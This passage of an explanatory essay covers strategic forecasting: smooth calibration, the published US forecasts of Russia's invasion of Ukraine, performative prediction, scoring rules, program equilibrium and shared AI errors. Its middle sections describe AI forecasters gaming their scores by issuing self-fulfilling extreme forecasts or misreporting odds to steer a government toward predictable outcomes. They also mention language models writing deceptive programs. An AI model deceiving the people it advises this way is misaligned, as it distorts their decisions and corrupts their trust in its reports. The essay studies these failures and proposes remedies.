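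Foster and Hart showed that a forecaster can still meet a weaker standard, *smooth calibration*, which pools forecasts that are close to each other before comparing them with what happened. Ordinary calibration checks each forecast value separately, even values as close as 29.99% and 30.01%. In their example, a forecaster says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. The forecaster fails the ordinary test badly, since it rained on 5% of the first group and 80% of the second. But it rained on 90 of the 300 days overall, or 30%, so the forecaster passes the smooth test.

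Against the rival that defies every forecast, a forecaster can say 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The rival then attacks only on even days, so attacks come half the time and every forecast is close to 50%. Foster and Hart proved that a forecasting rule can achieve smooth calibration against any strategy, using no randomness and only a limited stretch of the past. A rival that knows such a rule can work out the forecasts, so leaking them makes no difference.

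How useful this is depends on the rival. If the rival's response is fixed and changes continuously with the forecast, most of the rule's forecasts must be close to self-consistent, even when simply revising the forecast would produce ever wider swings. If two players both forecast this way and respond suitably, their play is close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every period. With ordinary calibration, only the long-run averages of play approach an equilibrium, and that equilibrium is of a weaker kind than Nash.

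Smooth calibration is nearly useless as a warning against a determined opponent. A government that hears "about 50%" every day can't tell which days the attacks will come, even though the rival knows. The calibration guarantee also applies to long sequences of forecasts, whereas a government may need to forecast only one war.

### Publishing the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine

Between late 2021 and February 2022, the United States and Britain told the world, including Russia, that they expected Russia to invade Ukraine. Jones (2026) traces these warnings in *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College monograph. In early November, President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to warn Vladimir Putin privately. The White House then gave the Washington Post material, published on December 3, that predicted an offensive on several fronts with as many as 175,000 troops.

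More detailed forecasts followed. In January, American officials said Russia had placed operatives in eastern Ukraine to stage an attack that it could blame on Ukrainians, and named four Ukrainian officials who they said were working for Russia. On February 3, they described a Russian plan for a fake video with corpses and with actors posing as mourners. On February 11, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the invasion could begin "any day now," and it began on February 24.

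The disclosures were meant to do more than deter Russia. According to Jones, American officials also wanted to discredit Russian excuses for war in advance, unite NATO and reassure its eastern members. A person familiar with the planning told Stars and Stripes (2022) that the main aim was to make people skeptical of staged events when they occurred, rather than to make them believe the forecast.

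Some who heard the forecast feared that it would fulfill itself. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and his advisers worried that American predictions could start a war, and that full mobilization would let Putin claim Ukraine was provoking one. Some NATO officials thought a strong response might provoke the invasion it was meant to prevent. Zelensky also feared an economic panic. A Ukrainian official told The Independent that the government became convinced about two weeks before the invasion that it was coming, but played down the danger in public. Fear of a self-fulfilling forecast therefore made it less likely that the forecast would defeat itself by getting Ukraine to prepare better defenses.

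Little evidence suggests that publishing the forecast caused the war. Burns left Moscow in early November believing that Putin had already decided to attack, a month before the December disclosure. On November 20, the head of Ukraine's military intelligence said he expected an attack in January or February. Both judgments come from Russia's opponents rather than from Russian records of the decision, but they make it unlikely that the later publicity created the plan.

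The forecast didn't stop the war either. Jones argues that Putin thought Russia could survive sanctions and win easily, and that Biden had ruled out sending American troops. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), an account based on more than 100 interviews, reports that the CIA and Britain's MI6 foresaw the invasion but assumed Russia would win quickly. Their forecast therefore gave Putin little reason to think an invasion would fail.

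The disclosures probably did more for relations among the allies. French and German officials doubted that Russia would invade, and Ukraine's doubts strengthened theirs. After a month of briefings, the allies agreed to plan for an invasion, though they still disagreed about how likely it was. A forecast can therefore be useful to people who don't fully believe it, if being caught unprepared would be much worse for them than preparing.

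American and British spies told the BBC's *Ukraine* that publicity had made it impossible for Russia to present the invasion as self-defense. NDU Press (2023), from the US National Defense University, similarly credits the disclosures with forcing Russia to keep inventing new justifications. But it acknowledges that this assumes Russia needed a staged provocation, or cared what Western audiences thought of it. Handel's paradox applies to these pretexts as well as to attacks, because if a predicted provocation never occurs, exposure may have prevented it or the prediction may have been wrong.

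Jones thinks the disclosures also disrupted and delayed Russia's plans. Intercepted messages showed that Russian officers were disturbed to find their plans in the news. On February 10, American analysts expected the attack around February 16 or 17, but it came about a week later. The disclosures may have delayed it, but it's also possible that the estimate was wrong or that Russian troops weren't ready.

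Publishing forecasts also has drawbacks. The rival can learn something from each release about where its secrets are leaking, then improve its security and make the next forecast less accurate. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* warned of the risk of crying wolf. The Moscow Times (2022) quoted a warning that exposing Putin's intentions left him fewer ways to back down without losing face. A private warning avoids this last problem, but Burns had already tried one.

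Russia could have proved the forecasters wrong by not invading, as Scriven's contrapredictive person would have done, but it evidently wanted Ukraine more than it wanted to embarrass American intelligence. After reading a forecast, a rival like this may change the timing and pretext of an attack, because those are easy to change, and still attack.

### Retraining on outcomes that the forecast has influenced

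A forecasting system learns from outcomes that its earlier forecasts may have influenced. A bank that considers an applicant risky charges more interest, which makes the applicant more likely to default. When the bank retrains its model on the new defaults, the predictions change, and so do the interest rates.

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this process settles. At each round, the forecaster trains the best model for the data that the previous model produced. They proved that the models converge to a single self-consistent one if ε < γ/β. The terms are:

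- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the model. The shift is measured by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the old pattern of outcomes into the new one.
- γ measures how strongly the loss, or penalty for inaccurate predictions, curves upward. With a large γ, the penalty rises steeply as the model moves away from the best one.
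- β limits how quickly the slope of that penalty can change when the model or the data changes.

Each round multiplies the distance from the self-consistent model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance is sure to shrink if this factor is below 1. For a single probability, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between forecast and outcome, γ and β are both 2. The true chance must then move by less than one point for each point of change in the forecast, which is the slope rule for the response function.

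Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to settle if any of the conditions is missing. If the penalty is a straight line instead of a curve, the model can jump between two extremes forever, no matter how weakly outcomes respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise finds that this kind of retraining is not guaranteed to settle without all three conditions. Abrupt responses break the sensitivity condition, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* points out that they are common, since people often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. For example, a general staff might call up reserves at a 70% chance of attack but not at 69%.

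The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same pattern of outcomes. A bank's customers may nearly fit this assumption, but a rival that studies the forecaster does not, because it may react differently to the same forecast a year later. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation based on real credit data, in which loan applicants changed details such as their number of open credit lines to get better scores. The applicants wanted loans and had no interest in making the bank's forecasts wrong.

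### Forecasters that prefer predictable outcomes

Retraining only fits a model to past outcomes. A forecaster that can predict how its forecasts affect events could instead choose the forecast that leads to the most predictable outcome.

Suppose a crisis has two stable forecasts of war, 30% and 95%. If the forecaster says 30%, war follows 30% of the time, and the average squared error is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If it says 95%, war follows 95% of the time, and the average squared error is only 0.0475. Both forecasts are calibrated, but a forecaster that only minimizes this error will say 95%, because that forecast makes the outcome easier to predict.

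Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means an expert gets the best average score by reporting what they believe. This holds if the forecast doesn't affect the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, but most later work took it for granted.

When the assumption fails, a dishonest forecast may get the best score. Suppose F(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The only self-consistent forecast is 50%, which has an average squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster announces that war is certain, the true chance rises to 90% and the error falls to 0.1. Announcing certain peace gives the same error. Retraining would lead to 50% because the slope, 0.8, is less than 1, but a forecaster that sought the best score would choose one of the extremes.

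Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem with some response functions. Under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best score is almost never self-consistent, unless it is 0% or 100%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) adds that the only self-consistent prediction can also be the least accurate one, as 50% is in this example.

In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, if the newspaper's AI system used the response function to minimize its squared error, it would announce that a bank run was certain. The true chance of a run after that announcement would be 94.6%.

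Whether a real system would behave this way depends on its training. Oesterheld and colleagues found that repeated retraining, some other common learning methods and prediction markets all lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a system might still come to exploit its influence. For example, it might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever of many systems had scored best after deployment. In the second case, developers would be keeping systems that happened to make the world more predictable, even if no system intended to.

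### Better scoring rules and competing forecasters

Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial remedy. The gap between a forecaster's best-scoring report and the truth is at most the forecast's influence multiplied by the reward for more extreme forecasts and divided by how sharply the scoring rule penalizes false reports. If the forecast's influence is limited, scoring rules for yes-or-no questions can be designed to make this gap arbitrarily small. They proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes, such as peace, a limited war and a nuclear war. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also presents rules that remove the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no events, in a model that includes audits.

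Even a perfect rule of this kind makes the forecaster honest without making it choose the forecast that leads to peace. In the crisis with stable forecasts of 30% and 95%, both forecasts are honest, so the rule allows either. Oesterheld and colleagues suggested using such a system only where there is a single self-consistent forecast and it is a desirable one. A government would have to know a lot about its rival to tell whether those conditions hold.

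Another approach is for the client to ask the forecaster what would happen after each possible action, and then choose one. This gives the forecaster a new way to cheat. In an example Hudson took from earlier work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, one action gives a 50% chance of the outcome the client wants and the other gives 25%. Suppose the client is a government that wants a settlement, and its options are talks (50%) and an ultimatum (25%). An honest forecaster leads it to choose talks, whose result is hard to predict.

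If the forecaster instead claims that talks have only a 20% chance, the government chooses the ultimatum. The forecaster's average score under a common logarithmic rule rises from −0.69 to −0.56, because the ultimatum has a 75% chance of failing and its outcome is therefore easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie, since the talks never take place.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. For each action, the government believes the most favorable forecast it receives. If one forecaster falsely says talks have a 20% chance and the other honestly says 50%, the government tries talks, and the liar loses about 0.22 on average. If both lie, either can gain 0.22 by telling the truth. A forecaster that exaggerates the chances of the ultimatum also loses, because the government may choose it and see the result.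 A forecaster no longer gains by steering the government toward a predictable outcome, since that would improve both forecasters' accuracy equally.

Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the government chooses its preferred action and receives a truthful forecast for it. The main version of the proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true odds. If two forecasters shared a mistake, both would score zero and neither would have a reason to correct it. In a toy environment, training forecasters to compete this way made predictions more accurate and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

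The proof also assumes that forecasts affect the outcome only through the government's choice of action. This assumption fails if the rival reads the forecasts. A rival that learns the government's advisers expect talks to fail may negotiate less seriously, so the chance that talks succeed if the government chooses them depends on the forecast. Governments that rely on competing forecasters would still need to keep the forecasts secret or work out how the rival would react to them.

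### Programs that read each other

Letting a rival see a player's whole decision procedure, not just the player's forecasts, can make cooperation possible. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who submit computer programs that can read each other before they act. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes his approach, in which both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise, so both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets a payoff of at most 1 instead of 3. Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*. It works in a single round, without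 reputations to protect or a court to enforce promises.

The arrangement breaks down easily, because two programs that behave identically but differ by one character will defect against each other. Oesterheld proposed a more robust program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it would do against it. The other program may in turn simulate the first.

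The small probability keeps the chain from going on forever. At 5%, some program in the chain will cooperate outright after 20 steps on average, and the programs above it will copy that choice. Morgenstern thought only an arbitrary decision could end the chain of reasoning between Holmes and Moriarty. Here the arbitrary decision is to cooperate, so both players' programs cooperate. A player who submits a program that always defects gets 4 only 5% of the time and 1 otherwise, averaging 1.15.

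Reading each other's programs doesn't determine which agreement the players reach. Programs can also sustain unequal bargains, or mutual defection, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone. In matching pennies the players have nothing to agree on, so a player who lets a rival read its program should have it toss a coin the rival can't see.

### Simulating a rival before trusting it

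Often only one side can inspect the other, and inspection takes effort. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn what it will do.

Suppose state A can sign an agreement with state B, whose AI system will either honor it or break it. Without an agreement, both get 0. If B honors it, both get 2, and if B breaks it, A loses 4 and B gets 3. If A can't check the agreement, B would break it, so A refuses to sign and both get 0.

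Suppose A can run an accurate simulation of B's system before deciding, and sign only if the system will comply. Running the simulation lowers A's payoff by 0.5. In equilibrium, A runs it one time in three and otherwise signs without checking, and B's system honors the agreement seven times out of eight. A's average payoff is 1.25 and B's is 2, so both do better than before. B still cheats sometimes, because if it never did, A would stop checking. If the simulation lowered A's payoff by only 0.1, B would cheat one time in 40.

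Simulation helps here because the only obstacle was that A couldn't trust B, but it doesn't help in every game. In Brams's version of chicken, the player known to have foresight yields, and Kovařík and his coauthors found games in which the possibility of simulation leaves both players worse off. They also proved that it is computationally hard, in general, to determine whether simulation allows an equilibrium that both players prefer.

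These results are theorems about programs that each side can examine, and hostile governments haven't publicly tried anything similar with AI systems that advise on war. A government would have to prove that the program it showed was the one it was using, and reveal enough for its rival to test without giving away secrets such as where its submarines are. Nobody can reliably tell what a modern language model will do by reading its billions of numerical settings, so the rival would have to run the model on many possible crises and hope that a real crisis resembled them.

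In 2025, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs for such games. The programs could read an opponent's code. Some were cooperative but others were deceptive, so being able to read a rival's program didn't guarantee good behavior.

### Rivals that use the same model

Two governments that use the same publicly available model can simulate each other's adviser without exchanging anything. If the model runs without randomness and each side can guess the other's prompt, every forecast becomes leaky in Foster and Hart's sense. In practice, the governments would have different secret information. They might also use different languages, which greatly changed some models' advice in Touchent's experiments.

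If the two systems do tend to make the same choice, the effect depends on the game. With the payoffs in the first section:

| Game | When both sides make the same choice |
|---|---|
| **Matching pennies** | The player who wants to match always wins |
| **Stag hunt** | Both hold back and get 4 each, or both arm and get 2 each |
| **Chicken** | Both yield and get 3 each, or both stand firm and get 0 each |

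If two players are so similar that they always make the same choice, neither state can end up arming alone in the stag hunt, but in chicken they also can't reach the outcomes in which exactly one side yields. Suppose copies of a model play chicken and each stands firm half the time. They collide in half of their encounters and have an average payoff of 1.5 each, whereas players who stand firm equally often but choose independently collide in a quarter of theirs and average 2.

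Copies could avoid this if they recognized each other and reasoned as Meulemans and colleagues' agents do, since each would see that they do better if both yield than if both collide. Experiments suggest that recognition has no consistent effect on today's models. In 2025, Olivia Long and Carter Teplica had language models play a repeated game in which each player could contribute to a common fund. They told some models that they were playing another AI system and others that they were playing themselves. The second group cooperated more than the first in some settings and less in others.

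There is better evidence that models share errors. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. The models were answering ordinary test questions rather than forecasting a rival, so the figure might be quite different in a crisis.

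Suppose two states' warning systems each raise a false alarm in 1% of crises. If their errors are independent, both systems will raise a false alarm in one crisis out of 10,000. If they always make the same errors, both will raise one in one crisis out of 100. Each side will then see the other going on alert just as its own system predicts an attack. This is the worst case for nuclear forces, because each side's alert seems to confirm the other's false alarm.

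But shared errors can do less harm than independent ones. In the stag hunt, suppose a state arms only when its system raises a false alarm. Independent errors leave one state arming alone in almost 2% of crises, which lowers the two states' combined payoff by 5 compared with mutual restraint. Identical errors make both arm in 1% of crises, which lowers it by 4. The average loss per crisis is about 0.1 with independent errors and 0.04 with identical ones. So similar models may reduce the harm from one-sided mistakes while making simultaneous mistakes more common. The increase in simultaneous mistakes matters more when two frightened states are far more dangerous than one.

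Second opinions, the usual protection against error, are also less useful when models are similar. A government that doubts its own system might consult an ally's, or hire two companies to compete, as Hudson proposed. If the systems tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, even when different companies built them and nobody has tampered with either.
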